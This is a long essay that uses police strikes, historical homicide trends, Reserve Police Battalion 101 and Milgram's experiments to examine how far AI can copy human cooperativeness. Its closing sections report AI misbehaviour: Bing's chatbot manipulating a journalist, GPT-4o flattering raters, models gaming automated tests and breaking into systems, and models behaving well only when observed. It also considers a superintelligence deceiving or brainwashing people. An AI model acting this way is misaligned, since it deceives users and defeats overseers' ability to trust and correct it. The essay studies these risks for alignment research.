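In September 1944 the German occupiers of Denmark disbanded the Danish police and sent 1,967 officers to concentration camps, according to The Copenhagen Post (2014). An unarmed watch corps patrolled instead for the remaining seven months or so of the occupation, and it seldom caught anyone except in the act. *General Prevention* (Andenaes, 1952) describes what followed, drawing on a book by Jørgen Trolle, who headed the state prosecutor's office in Copenhagen. The city had ten robberies in 1939, about ten a month by 1943, and more than 100 a month soon after the police were disbanded, and the number kept rising. Insurers' payments for theft rose at least tenfold. Courts gave much harsher sentences to the few offenders they tried, but this did not stop the increase.

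Fraud and embezzlement did not rise noticeably. Victims usually know who committed these crimes, so an embezzler could still lose his job at once and face prosecution after the war. Andenaes writes that rape and other sex offences did not seem to increase much either, but this is less certain because few victims could report a crime to the police in those months. ScienceNordic reports that the historian Sofie Lene Bak found a significant increase in convictions for sex crimes over the occupation as a whole.

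The Danish case only compares different periods in the same city. Robbery had already become about twelve times as common between 1939 and 1943, while the police were still working, so wartime conditions can clearly increase it without any loss of policing. Robbery might have risen further in the last winter of the war even with police, though probably not tenfold in so short a time.

On 7 October 1969, Montreal's 3,800 police officers stopped work over pay, and the city's firefighters joined them. The disorder lasted about 16 hours. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Murray Hill Riot (Montreal's Night of Terror)* lists seven bank robberies, more than 30 armed hold-ups and more than 450 break-ins. In a review of research on policing, the criminologist Lawrence Sherman cites 50 times the average number of bank robberies and 14 times the average number of commercial burglaries. Seven bank robberies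 in a day would be 50 times the average if the city normally had about one a week, so the bank robbery multiple is large partly because the usual number was small.

That evening, taxi drivers who resented a limousine company's monopoly at the airport led a crowd to its garage. Rioters burned vehicles, and a provincial police officer died in a gunfight. The crowd then moved downtown, where people looted more than 100 shops. Many of the rioters had grievances that predated the strike, and Montreal was already used to bombings and violent protests. Provincial police, federal police and soldiers all helped restore order, so the city was not completely unguarded.

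The police strike in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo in February 2017 lasted 22 days. Each state's Military Police patrol the streets, while a separate Civil Police investigates crimes. The law forbids the Military Police to strike, so officers' wives and other relatives blocked the barracks gates while the officers stayed inside. Bachett and Caruso (2025), in *Greves policiais*, report eight killings on the first Saturday, 17 on Sunday and 43 on Monday. That Monday the vehicle-theft unit recorded 200 cases in 24 hours, and looters emptied shops in several towns. Federal troops began to arrive the same day, and over the next three days there were between 12 and 17 killings a day.

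Three counts of deaths during the strike range from 210 to 224, or about ten a day. The state had 122 violent deaths in February 2016, about four a day, according to official records cited by Congresso em Foco. Bachett and Caruso put the normal average at six a day. Killings were therefore roughly 60 to 130 percent more frequent during the strike, depending on which baseline is right.

### Better comparisons

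None of the police strike studies that Sherman reviewed had a comparison group, so crime might have risen without the strikes. Dramatic strikes also attract more attention than quiet ones. One study of 11 American police strikes found no increase in crime, but Sherman considers it irrelevant because there was no strike on 89 percent of the days it counted as strike days. He rates more highly a Helsinki study in which researchers counted fights in public places and hospital admissions for injuries from assaults. These measures do not depend on police records, and both rose substantially during a strike in severe winter weather.

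*When the State steps down* (Mancha, 2022) compares daily deaths in Brazilian states where the police were on strike with deaths in other states at the same time. During 29 strikes by the Military Police, who patrol the streets, between 2000 and 2019, homicides were 45 percent above average. Homicides had not been rising before the strikes, and deaths in car accidents did not increase during them. When Mancha repeated the analysis as if each strike had happened a month earlier, the effect disappeared. During 194 strikes by the Civil Police, who investigate crimes, the average number of killings was indistinguishable from normal, which suggests that in the short run patrols deter more killings than investigations do.

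An earlier study of 13 Brazilian strikes found an increase of only 16 percent, but it used monthly figures. Most Military Police strikes last less than a week, so a monthly total combines a few violent days with several ordinary weeks.

### How few people it takes

The great majority of people in these places did not rob or kill anyone, just as most survivors of floods and earthquakes do not. Time reported in 1969 that a fairly small band of criminals, militant students and separatists had done most of the damage in Montreal, and that opportunists joined in once the looting began. Ordinary citizens mostly amused themselves by running red lights. If the strike in Espírito Santo led to 120 extra killings, each by a different person, the killers made up about one in 33,000 of the state's roughly four million residents.

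Many of the people who killed during these strikes were probably already involved in violent conflicts. Mancha examined a 2020 strike in Fortaleza, where two gangs were fighting over the drug trade. In the districts they disputed, suspected gang members accounted for about 70 percent of the increase in deaths. Mancha explains this with a model in which attacking is less risky for both gangs when police are absent. Both might prefer a truce, but neither can trust the other to keep it, so both attack.

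Not everyone killed in Espírito Santo was a gang member. Herkenhoff, Melo and Almeida (2021), in *Criminologia antropofágica*, report that 189 people died of gunshot wounds, most of them in what looked like executions. Only 94 of the 192 victims a newspaper identified had a criminal conviction or a pending case. Residents of poor districts described death squads, and some suspected police officers connected with the strike. About 20 hooded men who said they were police killed a 21-year-old as he arrived home. If officers committed some of these murders, the strike increased violence partly by freeing the police from supervision.

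A crime rate can change greatly while the typical person's behavior stays the same. Suppose a city of a million people has 100 robberies a month. The police then disappear, and 500 residents each start to rob someone twice a month. Robberies rise to 1,100 a month, although 99.95 percent of residents behave exactly as before. The city needs police, but the rise in robberies is not evidence that most residents would rob people without them.

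The violent minority also affects how everyone else lives. In Espírito Santo, schools, clinics and shops closed, buses stopped running and most people stayed at home. Wealthy districts hired guards, some of whom were serving police officers, according to interviews that Bachett and Caruso cite. Some poor districts relied on residents' patrols, and in others militias or drug traffickers took over.

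Crime can also spread to people who would not have started it. Trolle thought that Copenhagen's habitual criminals were the first to take advantage of the absence of police, and that weaker characters followed when they saw crimes go unpunished. Andenaes describes a similar process in Norway, where boys stole truckloads of weapons, radios and fur coats from a poorly guarded military arsenal after hearing from friends how easy it was. He suggests that each felt less guilty as more of them joined in. Cooperation in public goods games can break down in a similar way.

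The share of people who break a law depends heavily on which law it is. In 1945 the Norwegian government called in paper money and made people register their bank accounts and securities. In some districts, people had previously declared only a small percentage of their bank holdings. Andenaes concluded that almost everyone who could evade tax without risk had done so, though some may have felt justified in hiding money from a government under German control. Most people have a strong norm against robbery and follow it even when no police are around. Norms about tax and parking are often weaker, so compliance depends more on enforcement.

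These breaks in policing lasted between a day and eight months, too short to show whether the norm against robbery would survive if nobody enforced it for a generation. Andenaes argued that punishment, besides frightening people, strengthens their moral inhibitions by expressing society's disapproval and helps them form law-abiding habits. If he was right, some of the honesty that survived the loss of the police came from earlier policing.

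### The long fall in European homicide

Over several centuries, habits and norms can change as well as enforcement. Eisner (2003), in *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime*, collected about 390 local homicide estimates from coroners' reports, court records and similar sources, and combined them with national statistics from later periods. The table gives his averages for Europe.

| Period | Homicides per 100,000 people a year |
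|---|---|
| 13th and 14th centuries | 32 |
| 15th century | 41 |
| 16th century | 19 |
| 17th century | 11 |
| 18th century | 3.2 |
| 19th century | 2.6 |
| 20th century | 1.4 |

Homicide rates fell at different times in different regions. In the sixteenth century, the average estimated rate was 7 in England and 47 in Italy. By 1800 to 1824 these figures were 2 and 18, and by 1950 to 1974 they were 0.7 and 1.3. Rates also rose at times, including in most of Europe between the 1950s and the early 1990s.

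The medieval figures are rough. Royal judges who visited London in 1278 recorded 145 killings over about 25 years. If London had 40,000 inhabitants, the rate was about 15 per 100,000 a year, but if it had 80,000, as some historians now think, the rate was half that. Some historians consider such calculations worthless because the records and population figures are too uncertain. The evidence for later centuries is much better. Sweden began national death statistics in the mid-eighteenth century, when its homicide rate was 1.3 per 100,000. Modern medicine cannot account for most of the decline, because doctors could do little for serious wounds before the late nineteenth century.

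Genetic change is also an unlikely explanation. Even at the rate in the earlier calculation about executions, the average temper would have shifted by only about 0.06 standard deviations over the roughly 16 generations between 1500 and 1900, far too little to explain such a large fall in violence. Eisner also found that the age and sex of violent offenders hardly changed over the centuries, so whatever makes young men more violent than other people seems to have persisted while overall violence fell.

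The sociologist Norbert Elias developed the best-known explanation in the 1930s. As kings took control of the use of force, nobles had to compete for favour at court instead of fighting. Trade also made people depend on longer chains of strangers. Both changes rewarded people who could control their tempers and plan ahead, and over generations people learned to restrain themselves without outside pressure. In Elias's account, then, states and commerce reduced violence by increasing self-control. The theory fits the evidence that violence among elites fell especially sharply.

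But strong states did not always have low homicide rates. Some Italian cities had as many as one police officer for every 145 inhabitants and remained very violent. Homicide fell early in the Low Countries, which had no powerful central government, and in England, which had few officials and little armed force. Eisner suggests that the state's legitimacy and people's trust in it mattered more than its power to coerce. The case for commerce is also incomplete, because the industrial, urban regions where homicide was lowest in the nineteenth century also had higher literacy and better education. Nobody can test the personalities of people who died centuries ago, and inferring low self-control from the number of killings would be circular.

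Another possibility is that people stopped believing that honour required violence. Eisner recounts how Welti Oechen, a butcher in late fourteenth-century Zurich, stabbed another butcher to death for insulting his family. The judges called it an "honourable manslaughter", and Oechen paid the victim's family and lived respectably afterwards. He may have had as much self-control as a modern butcher but lived among people who expected him to avenge an insult.

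The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *US Homicide in Historical Perspective* (2024) attributes low homicide rates to successful nation building, which requires more than setting up governing institutions. The historian Randolph Roth found that homicide in colonial New England dropped suddenly even though courts, policing and the economy had not improved. It fell as the colonists came to feel strong Protestant and racial solidarity during wars against Native Americans and the French. Solidarity can therefore make people less violent towards each other while they kill outsiders.

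### Guns and village courts among the Enga

*Toward Peace* (Polly Wiessner and Nitze Pupu, 2012) describes a large rise and fall in violence within about 20 years among the Enga, who farm in the highlands of Papua New Guinea. Enga clans had long fought each other over land, pigs and insults, using bows, arrows and spears. Leaders on both sides would eventually arrange peace by exchanging pigs and other wealth as compensation for the dead.

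Around 1990 young Enga men began to fight with shotguns and military rifles, and the average number of deaths per war rose several-fold. Some gunmen hired themselves out to other clans, and older leaders could no longer control them. The Enga's brains had not changed, and they were still fighting over many of the same things, but the new weapons had upset the balance of power between clans and between young men and their elders.

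Exhausted by these wars, many communities turned to village courts. The state had set up the courts, but local magistrates ran them, heard cases in public and relied heavily on custom. The magistrates aimed to restore relations by arranging compensation soon after the first deaths, before revenge could escalate. The guns were still there, but by about 2010 most wars ended after only a few deaths.

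Wiessner and Pupu had no control group, and churches and people's wish for schools and business also encouraged peace. The courts may have succeeded partly because people already wanted the wars to end. The peace has also been fragile. In February 2024, one clash between armed groups in Enga killed dozens of people. Still, the Enga case is good evidence that the rules for settling disputes can greatly change the number of deaths, even when people still have the means to kill.

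### Reserve Police Battalion 101

Institutions can direct people toward good or bad ends. This doesn't show up in homicide statistics, because they leave out state-ordered killings. Eisner's average homicide rate for Germany and Switzerland between 1925 and 1949 is 1.4 per 100,000, lower than in any earlier period, although the German state murdered about six million Jews and millions of other people during those years.

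Some of the killers belonged to Reserve Police Battalion 101, a unit of about 500 men, mostly from Hamburg. Many were workers in their thirties or forties, and most had not joined the Nazi party. On 13 July 1942, near the Polish village of Józefów, their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, told them to round up the village's Jews, send the men fit for work to a labour camp, and shoot everyone else, including women and children. Trapp, visibly distressed, then said that any of the older men who did not feel up to the task could step out.

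About a dozen men did so. The others shot roughly 1,500 people that day. The historian Christopher Browning reconstructed the massacre in *Ordinary Men* (1992), using post-war interrogations. He estimates that 10 to 20 percent of those assigned to the firing squads got out of the shooting, including men who asked to stop after they had begun or hid until it was over. By late 1943 the battalion had shot at least 38,000 Jews and forced 45,000 more onto trains to the Treblinka extermination camp.

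Fear of punishment is a poor explanation, since Trapp protected the men who stepped out. Defence lawyers in post-war trials also never documented a case of someone being severely punished for refusing to kill unarmed civilians. Browning thinks conformity mattered most. Anyone who stepped out left a horrible job to his comrades and risked looking weak or critical of them. Many of the killers were therefore cooperating in a narrow sense, because they accepted something unpleasant for the sake of their group. Browning thinks deference to authority, careerism, propaganda and the effect of repeated killing also contributed.

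Daniel Goldhagen studied many of the same interrogations and reached a different conclusion in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996). He argues that most of the men killed Jews because they had learned from German culture a form of antisemitism that made it seem right. He cites as evidence their needless cruelty, the photographs they took as souvenirs, and the offer itself, since men who could refuse and did not were presumably willing.

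Browning accepts that antisemitism mattered but replies that it cannot be the whole explanation. The battalion also shot non-Jewish Polish civilians, and men from other countries, with different political cultures, took part in massacres of Jews elsewhere. Fourteen Luxembourgers served in Battalion 101, and little in the testimony suggests that they behaved differently from the Germans.

Much of the dispute depends on how far to trust the interrogations, most of which took place in the 1960s. Under West German law, a killing counted as murder if it had a base motive such as racial hatred, so suspects had a strong reason to deny that motive. Goldhagen therefore rejected claims of innocence or reluctance unless other evidence supported them. Browning replied that this rule excludes most of the evidence that could count against Goldhagen's theory.

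In effect, Goldhagen attributes the killing mainly to an internalised norm, and Browning mainly to pressure from the unit and the state at the time. Both explain it by the society around the men, without assuming that their brains were unusual. How quickly the men became mass murderers fits Browning's explanation better, but they were also cruel when nobody demanded it, which suggests that many of them shared the regime's contempt for its victims.

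### Milgram's experiments

In 1961 and 1962 the psychologist Stanley Milgram studied obedience under controlled conditions at Yale University. Each participant believed he was helping with research on memory. An experimenter told him to give another man, the "learner", an electric shock for every wrong answer, increasing it by 15 volts each time, up to 450. The learner was working with Milgram and received no shocks. In the first version, the learner sat in another room, pounded on the wall at 300 volts, and then stopped responding. Of the 40 participants in that version, 26 continued to 450 volts.

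Milgram then changed one feature at a time. The table shows how many participants continued to 450 volts in some of these versions.

| Version | Continued to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| A second person presses the switch while the participant helps | 92.5% |
| Learner in another room, pounding on the wall | 65% |
| Learner in the same room | 40% |
| Participant must force the learner's hand onto a metal plate | 30% |
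| Experimenter gives instructions by telephone | 21% |
| Two other "teachers" refuse to go on | 10% |
| Participant chooses the voltage | 2.5% |
| Two experimenters give opposite instructions | 0% |

Most versions had only 40 participants, so each percentage could easily be off by 10 or 15 points, but the differences between versions are far too large to be chance. When participants could choose the voltage, only one of 40 went to the maximum, so those who obeyed in the other versions probably had little wish to hurt anybody. People from the same population behaved very differently depending on who gave the instructions, how close the victim was and what others did. Nearly everyone stopped when two other teachers or a second experimenter challenged the experimenter's authority.

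Later researchers could not ethically repeat the whole procedure. Jerry Burger (2009) stopped at 150 volts, when the learner first demands to be let out. He chose this point because 79 percent of those who passed it in Milgram's experiments had continued to 450 volts. In his basic version, 70 percent of participants were ready to continue, compared with 82.5 percent in Milgram's equivalent. Dariusz Doliński and colleagues (2017) used a similar limit in Poland, and 72 of 80 people reached it. These studies suggest that obedience of this kind did not disappear after the 1960s, but they cannot show how many people would now continue to 450 volts.

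Some of Milgram's participants suspected the shocks were fake. Gina Perry and colleagues (2020) analysed questionnaires from his archive and found that people who were sure the learner was in pain were less likely to obey. The 65 percent figure therefore probably overstates how many people would knowingly torture a stranger because a scientist told them to.

### Obedience or commitment to a cause?

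Milgram thought people who accept an authority enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as carrying out someone else's wishes and no longer feel responsible for the result. But many participants argued, sweated or tried to help the learner by stressing the right answer, rather than following orders passively.

Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher propose instead that people continued because they identified with the experimenter and believed in the scientific purpose of the study, which they call engaged followership. It explains why obedience fell when the experimenter left the room or the learner came closer, since both changes make it easier to identify with the learner. With Joanne Smith, Haslam and Reicher asked other people to read descriptions of Milgram's versions and judge whether each would lead participants to identify more with the experimenter or the learner. These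 judgements correlated closely with how many people had obeyed in each version.

They also point to the experimenter's script. If a participant hesitated, the experimenter first asked him to continue, then said the experiment required it, then that it was essential. Only the fourth line, "You have no other choice, you must go on", was plainly an order, and nobody in Burger's study continued after hearing it. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because everyone who heard the fourth line had already resisted the first three. Haslam, Reicher and Megan Birney (2014) avoided the problem by giving each participant only one kind of instruction, in a milder task where participants chose insulting words for groups of people. Appeals to science kept people going longer than direct orders.

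Interviews recorded straight after Milgram's experiments fit this theory less well. Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz (2017) found that obedient participants most often said they had not believed the learner was really being harmed, while fewer mentioned the importance of science. They may have been making excuses, but what they described was trust that the experimenter would keep everyone safe, which is different from sharing his goals.

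Haslam and Reicher's account nevertheless fits the variation between versions of Milgram's experiment better than blind obedience does, and it has some bearing on Battalion 101. When Trapp gave the order, he also told his men that bombs were falling on women and children in Germany, presenting the massacre as part of a war in which they had a side. The comparison is limited because Milgram's participants thought they were causing pain for an hour at most, while the policemen killed people at close range for more than a year.

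### The people who refused

Individual differences also mattered, because people in the same situation made different choices. Lieutenant Heinz Buchmann, who ran his family's timber business in Hamburg, learned of the planned massacre at Józefów the evening before. He said he would not take part in shooting defenceless women and children, and asked for another assignment. His superiors put him in charge of escorting the Jewish men to a labour camp. He kept refusing to take part in shootings, and later got a transfer back to Hamburg.

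Even Buchmann's refusal depended partly on his circumstances. He explained afterwards that he had a business to return to and did not need a career in the police, unlike younger officers who wanted promotion. He was also willing to help with the deportation, but not with the shooting. But other men with civilian jobs stayed in the firing squads, so his circumstances alone do not explain his refusal.

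In the first version of Milgram's experiment, all 40 men received the same instructions, and 14 stopped before the end. Alan Elms and Milgram (1966) later compared 20 participants who had obeyed the experimenter with 20 who had defied him. The obedient participants scored higher on a questionnaire measuring authoritarian attitudes.

Laurent Bègue and colleagues (2015) measured the personalities of 66 people eight months after they had taken part in a French version of Milgram's experiment, staged as a television game show. More agreeable and conscientious participants had tended to give stronger shocks. The sample is small, but the result makes sense if agreeable people dislike letting down a host and conscientious people finish what they have agreed to do. The same qualities would make them good colleagues in an institution with decent aims.

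## Copying human social drives, whole brains or human behaviour into AI

In the French version of Milgram's experiment, agreeable, conscientious people tended to give stronger shocks, even though such people seem like good models for a machine. How a copy of such a person would behave depends on which parts of the person it includes and on its surroundings.

### Three kinds of copy

Engineers could try to copy human cooperativeness in three ways. They could write human-like social drives into a brain-like AGI, a hypothetical general AI that learns and chooses using algorithms similar to the human brain's. They could scan one adult's brain in enough detail to run it as a computer simulation, called a whole brain emulation. Or they could train a language model to imitate what people write, as AI companies already do.

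| Kind of copy | Innate dispositions | Internalised norms | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-like AGI with human-like drives | Those that engineers choose and manage to rebuild | None at first | None |
| Whole brain emulation | Those of the person scanned | Those of the person scanned | None |
| Language model trained on human text | None directly, but it imitates people who have them | A mixture from everyone who wrote the text | None |

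An emulated hotel receptionist would remember the camera over the desk, but the camera would be gone. Whoever ran the emulation would have to set up any new institution for monitoring and penalising it.

Brain-like AGI does not exist yet. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026), Byrnes writes that the people working towards something like it include the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Rich Sutton and some of his colleagues at the research organisation Astera. He says nobody has yet worked out how to write code that would give such an AI good motives.

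Emulation is also a long way off. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a wiring map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. A human brain is more than a million times larger than that sample, and a wiring map alone does not reproduce how the cells behave.

### What language models take from human text

Language models are the only one of the three in everyday use. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text, and its predictions then become its output. Byrnes argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) that this is why today's models are not ruthless, since most of the people they imitate are not ruthless either. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people.)

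But models learn people's vices from the same text. In *Four LLM loss functions, four flavors of LLM misalignment* (2026), Byrnes gives the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in 2023 picked fights, acted jealous and tried to persuade a journalist to leave his wife. He attributes this to imitation, because the chatbot had been trained only to imitate.

Companies now add training stages that reward a model for results. When human raters choose the answers they prefer, models learn to flatter the raters, as OpenAI's GPT-4o did. When an automatic test checks the answer, models may learn to pass the test by any means. Byrnes connects this with incidents in 2026 in which models from several companies broke into other organisations' systems. When another AI judges the work, models may learn to trick it. Byrnes warns that language models are not his main area of expertise.

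These habits can coexist in one model, which may infer what kind of test it is facing and act accordingly. Its polite behaviour in conversation is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave when a program is checking its code. The public goods experiments showed that people also behave differently under different rules, but people, unlike the model, have not been trained on millions of automatically graded exercises.

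Whether the human influence will last depends on how much of a model's ability comes from imitation. In *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (July 2026), Byrnes argued that most of it still does, rather than from reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system learns to choose whatever brings more reward. He thinks imitation cannot take an AI far beyond human knowledge, so he expects companies to keep adding methods that search for any action that achieves a goal. In his view, these methods produce ruthlessness by default. Since he first made this argument, AI systems have solved open problems in mathematics, but their training combined imitation with reinforcement learning, so it is unclear which was responsible.

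One reader objected that human inventors also pursue distant goals, and their social instincts usually keep them from being ruthless. The reader suggested that a model that learned to imitate how people invent things might acquire the same restraint. Byrnes replied by imagining millions of models in a sealed box, making discoveries for thousands of years. He argued that something would have to select which new ideas to keep, and that this selection would gradually matter more as the influence of the original human text faded.

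*I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* is also sceptical of relying on what models learn from people. Its author accepts that training can easily bring out a helpful character, because the training text contains many examples of what people mean by "helpful". But the author considers this an incomplete account of even current AI behaviour, and a risky basis for making a superintelligence safe.

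### Berg's proposal and the equal-power objection

In 2022, Berg proposed copying the cause of good behaviour into AI instead of the behaviour itself. He observes that many plans for AI safety give a person some crucial decision. In debate, for example, AIs argue against each other and a human judge picks the winner. Most people would be comfortable with an ordinary judge but not with a psychopath, so Berg infers that ordinary brains run particular computations that make them trustworthy. He hopes that mathematical models of social choices will help scientists identify these computations. If engineers could then build them into an AGI, a human judge might not be needed.

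Berg expects critics to say that human moral thinking is too flawed to copy, because people are jealous, short-sighted and preoccupied with status. He replies that engineers could leave out envy and keep altruism, but he doubts that the good and bad parts separate neatly, since someone who loves a neighbour may also hate the neighbour's killer. He puts more weight on people's ability to recognise faults in their own values. That ability is useful, but people don't always act on the faults they recognise. Major Trapp, for example, was visibly distressed by his orders at Józefów but passed them on anyway.

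Another worry is that human values would become dangerous in a far more intelligent mind. Berg answers that among people, intelligence has no meaningful correlation with prosocial behaviour, so increasing an agent's intelligence should not change its values. A reader pointed out that people differ very little in intelligence compared with the gap between people and a superintelligence. Greater intelligence would also bring greater power, and those correlations do not measure how power affects behaviour.

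Other readers thought Berg had underrated experience. They argued that people become trustworthy over 30 to 50 years of dealing with others who judge them, bargain with them and care for them. Berg replied that toddlers and chimpanzees help others without such a history, and that experience may only fine-tune what was there from the start. The studies of children suggest that experience does more, since older children's willingness to give up food came to match that of the adults around them. Berg also replied, more convincingly, that an AGI with the right algorithms could acquire a social history during its training. But the AGI would need a society to train in, and what it learned would depend on that society.

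A reader objected that human values may hold only among people of roughly equal power, and Berg replied that he had not given the question much thought. He took the objection to mean that kindness would work less well in a very unequal world, where others exploit anyone too trusting. Such exploitation is mainly a problem for the weaker party, but a powerful AGI would be the stronger party and would have little to fear from anyone it harmed.

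Suppose someone could gain 10 by stealing an object worth 20 to its owner, and cares about other people's losses 0.3 times as much as about their own. The owner's loss counts as 6, so the theft is still worth 4 to them. A 10 percent chance of losing more than 40 in retaliation is enough to prevent it. Without that threat, the person steals, even though their concern for others hasn't changed. Only people who give others' losses at least half the weight of their own would hold back without any threat. If an engineer measured the 0.3 in law-abiding people and copied it accurately into an AI, the AI would still steal in this situation if it faced no threat of retaliation.

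Some readers cited the saying that power corrupts, and one mentioned how people treat animals other than pets. Another noted that some rulers have been benevolent, and so thought that good behaviour comes partly from mutual restraint and partly from character. The evidence on rulers and on students with power over others supports that view. Many people behaved worse when they had more power, but some held back.

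A reader also proposed investigating this for AI by training simulated agents with very different amounts of computing power, seeing whether the stronger ones stayed prosocial, and adjusting their drives until they did. That would be a more direct test than arguing from human history, but it would cover only the imbalances in the simulation, and an agent that recognised the test might behave well for that reason alone.

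### The drives that Byrnes would rebuild

Byrnes has spent years working on the neuroscience that a plan like Berg's requires. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* summarises his view of the brain as two interacting systems. One learns from experience, rather like an artificial neural network. The other is mostly hard-wired and sends the reward signals that shape this learning, so that pain feels bad and eating when hungry feels good.

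Byrnes thinks some of these signals respond to other people's feelings. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he distinguishes four of them by whether a person sees the other as a friend or an enemy, and whether the other is thinking about that person.

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: I want them to be happy and not to suffer | Approval Reward: I want them to like and admire me |
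| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: I want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: I want to pick a fight with them |

These drives are hypothetical. Byrnes attributes them to a few groups of cells in the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain, but he inferred from more general principles that these cells exist and produce the drives.

In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes explains how a wish for approval could turn into a conscience. If my friend Zoe is paying attention to me and looks pleased, I feel good. The feeling then spreads to times when Zoe is absent and I only imagine what she would think. I start to follow the norms of people I admire and take pride in following them, even when nobody is watching. He thinks this happens in most people's heads thousands of times a day.

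If he is right, Approval Reward is an innate disposition to internalise other people's norms. This fits the experiment in which children became more or less generous depending on what an adult in a video said was right. It also means Approval Reward can make people follow terrible norms. The policemen at Józefów who stayed in the firing squads to avoid looking weak were probably responding to something like it.

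In a discussion of *Social drives 2*, a reader noted that Approval Reward can sustain a norm but cannot explain how it started, especially when breaking it harms nobody, as with wearing unfashionable clothes. Byrnes agreed that this needed more thought and suggested that other causes first create a social pattern. An AI with the same drive would also get the content of its norms from something other than that drive.

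Byrnes would give an AI both Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, because sympathy alone could be disastrous. A powerful AI that only wanted people to feel pleasure might strap everyone to a table and put them on a heroin drip. He argues that pride and respect for others' wishes counteract this in people. A workable strength for sympathy should lie somewhere between having no effect and overwhelming everything else, but he does not know where.

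### Why he would not copy people exactly

Byrnes warns against "slavishly copying" human social instincts, partly because some of them are undesirable, such as bloodlust, teenage angst and a craving for status. Engineers might remove the two hostile drives by making the AI treat everyone as a friend. It could still stop bullies out of sympathy for their victims. But people may understand an emotion partly by briefly simulating it, so an AI with no spite might misread people who feel it. Byrnes thinks the AI might need a little spite, perhaps only during training.

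He also points out that human drives have always operated in a human body, within a human culture and at human speed. The body matters because people seem to recognise each other partly through innate responses to faces, voices, ways of walking and soft touch. Engineers would have to replace these responses with software that detects people. If the software missed people, the AI might care about them as little as people care about bacteria. If it also responded to things that aren't people, the AI might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

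Even people who recognise others can stop sympathising with them. Byrnes notes that another person's suffering is unpleasant to think about, which gives people a motive to avoid thinking about it. An AI with a faithful copy of human sympathy might learn to do the same.

Culture affects whose approval a person wants. Byrnes thinks engineers would have an advantage over parents, because they could choose whose approval an AI finds rewarding, while parents can't choose whom their teenagers admire. But children also spend years depending on people who are stronger and more knowledgeable than they are and who often catch them lying. An AI that learned much faster than its teachers might be in that position only briefly.

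The engineering is also unfinished. An AI would need a reason to pay attention to people and concepts of human emotions that its reward system could recognise. Byrnes thinks a full working model of human emotions would help, but nobody has one.

### Does honesty need a chance of being caught?

Suppose a programmer secretly presses a reward button whenever a robot appears to follow the rules. Byrnes argues in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* that the robot would learn to want to be seen following the rules, and would have no reason to follow them unobserved. Similarly, reinforcement learning meant to teach that lying is bad can instead teach that getting caught is bad.

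Some human honesty may work like this too. In his 2026 notes, Byrnes debates the question through an imaginary pessimist and optimist. The pessimist points out that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught, and that this deters him because getting caught is at least conceivable. A superintelligence, the pessimist argues, could make plans with practically no chance of detection, and then nothing would hold it back. If it wanted admiration, it could brainwash people into adoring it, which would be more reliable than earning their respect.

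On this view, Approval Reward produces cooperation only among people who are powerful enough to catch and shame one another. The pessimist adds that people also start to behave badly when they have unchecked power or spend too long without social contact. Pride might keep someone honest for a while, but it would eventually need reinforcement from real approval and embarrassment.

A drive can keep working after the conditions that favoured it have gone, as Powers and colleagues accept. In *What’s your take on why Approval Reward was selected for*, an exchange with Byrnes, a reader guessed that Approval Reward evolved because people meet repeatedly and need good reputations. Even if that is right, the drive's origin would not by itself support the pessimist.

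The optimist answers that people also take pride in their virtues, regardless of what anyone will find out. Byrnes explains how this could work in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026). In his example, Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex could win Hugh's approval by tricking him into believing that Alex is honest. But as soon as Alex thinks of this plan, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it, so the plan feels bad however likely it is to succeed.

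An AI that tries to maximise a person's future approval has a reason to deceive or manipulate that person. Judging each plan by what the person would think of it now removes that reason, because people generally disapprove of plans to brainwash them. Some people try to live up to an admired figure they could never meet or deceive, such as Jesus or a cartoon character.

Byrnes also examines his own honesty. He worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person would hardly mind, but disagreeing with people in public barely bothers him, even though he knows it annoys them. He concludes that he mainly cares about being honest and correct, and that fear of disapproval is secondary. He adds that some people act on their self-image even when they are sure nobody will find out, or when they expect the people they care about most to despise them for it.

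Byrnes's introspection is limited evidence, since he is one man and describes himself as more neurotic than most. But people clearly do behave as he describes. Norwegian diplomats left no parking tickets unpaid even though nobody could make them pay, and Lieutenant Buchmann refused to shoot civilians while hundreds of his comrades obeyed. Both cases still involved social influence, since the diplomats had colleagues and Buchmann had a life to return to in Hamburg.

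Readers raised several problems with the story of Alex and Hugh. Alex might avoid the trick because Hugh could discover it and turn against him, so the chance of getting caught would matter again. If imagined approval drifts away from what is good, nothing corrects it. An AI might also come to identify with other AIs and seek their approval instead of people's. Byrnes acknowledges that Alex's other desires may outweigh his pride. He responds to the observation that most people seek approval from real people by saying that he needs only a few exceptions. If some people sometimes act from pride alone, brains can do it, and engineers might learn how.

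A deeper difficulty is keeping an AI's sense of right and wrong reliable as the world changes. An AI might learn not to lie by talking with people, and later design the systems that decide what everyone reads. If it keeps learning from people's reactions, it may learn to avoid only the manipulation they notice. If it stops, its old idea of lying may not cover what it can now do. Byrnes finds both options unattractive, but observes that human societies face the same dilemma.

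He comes to believe that virtue can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in a mind with the right set-up. He also warns against mistaking caution for kindness. An AI that behaved well only for fear of getting caught would wait to misbehave until it had a very good plan, and until then it would look the same to a human observer as a kind one.

### Two routes to pride in honesty

Byrnes describes two ways someone might come to take pride in a trait, using the example of Bob, a proud wine connoisseur. In the "person-first" route, Bob's friends and favourite celebrities admire people who know about wine, so he learns about it and enjoys their approval, including the approval he imagines. In the "desire-first" route, Bob starts out loving wine. He then admires other enthusiasts, imagines how they would see him and becomes proud of his own expertise.

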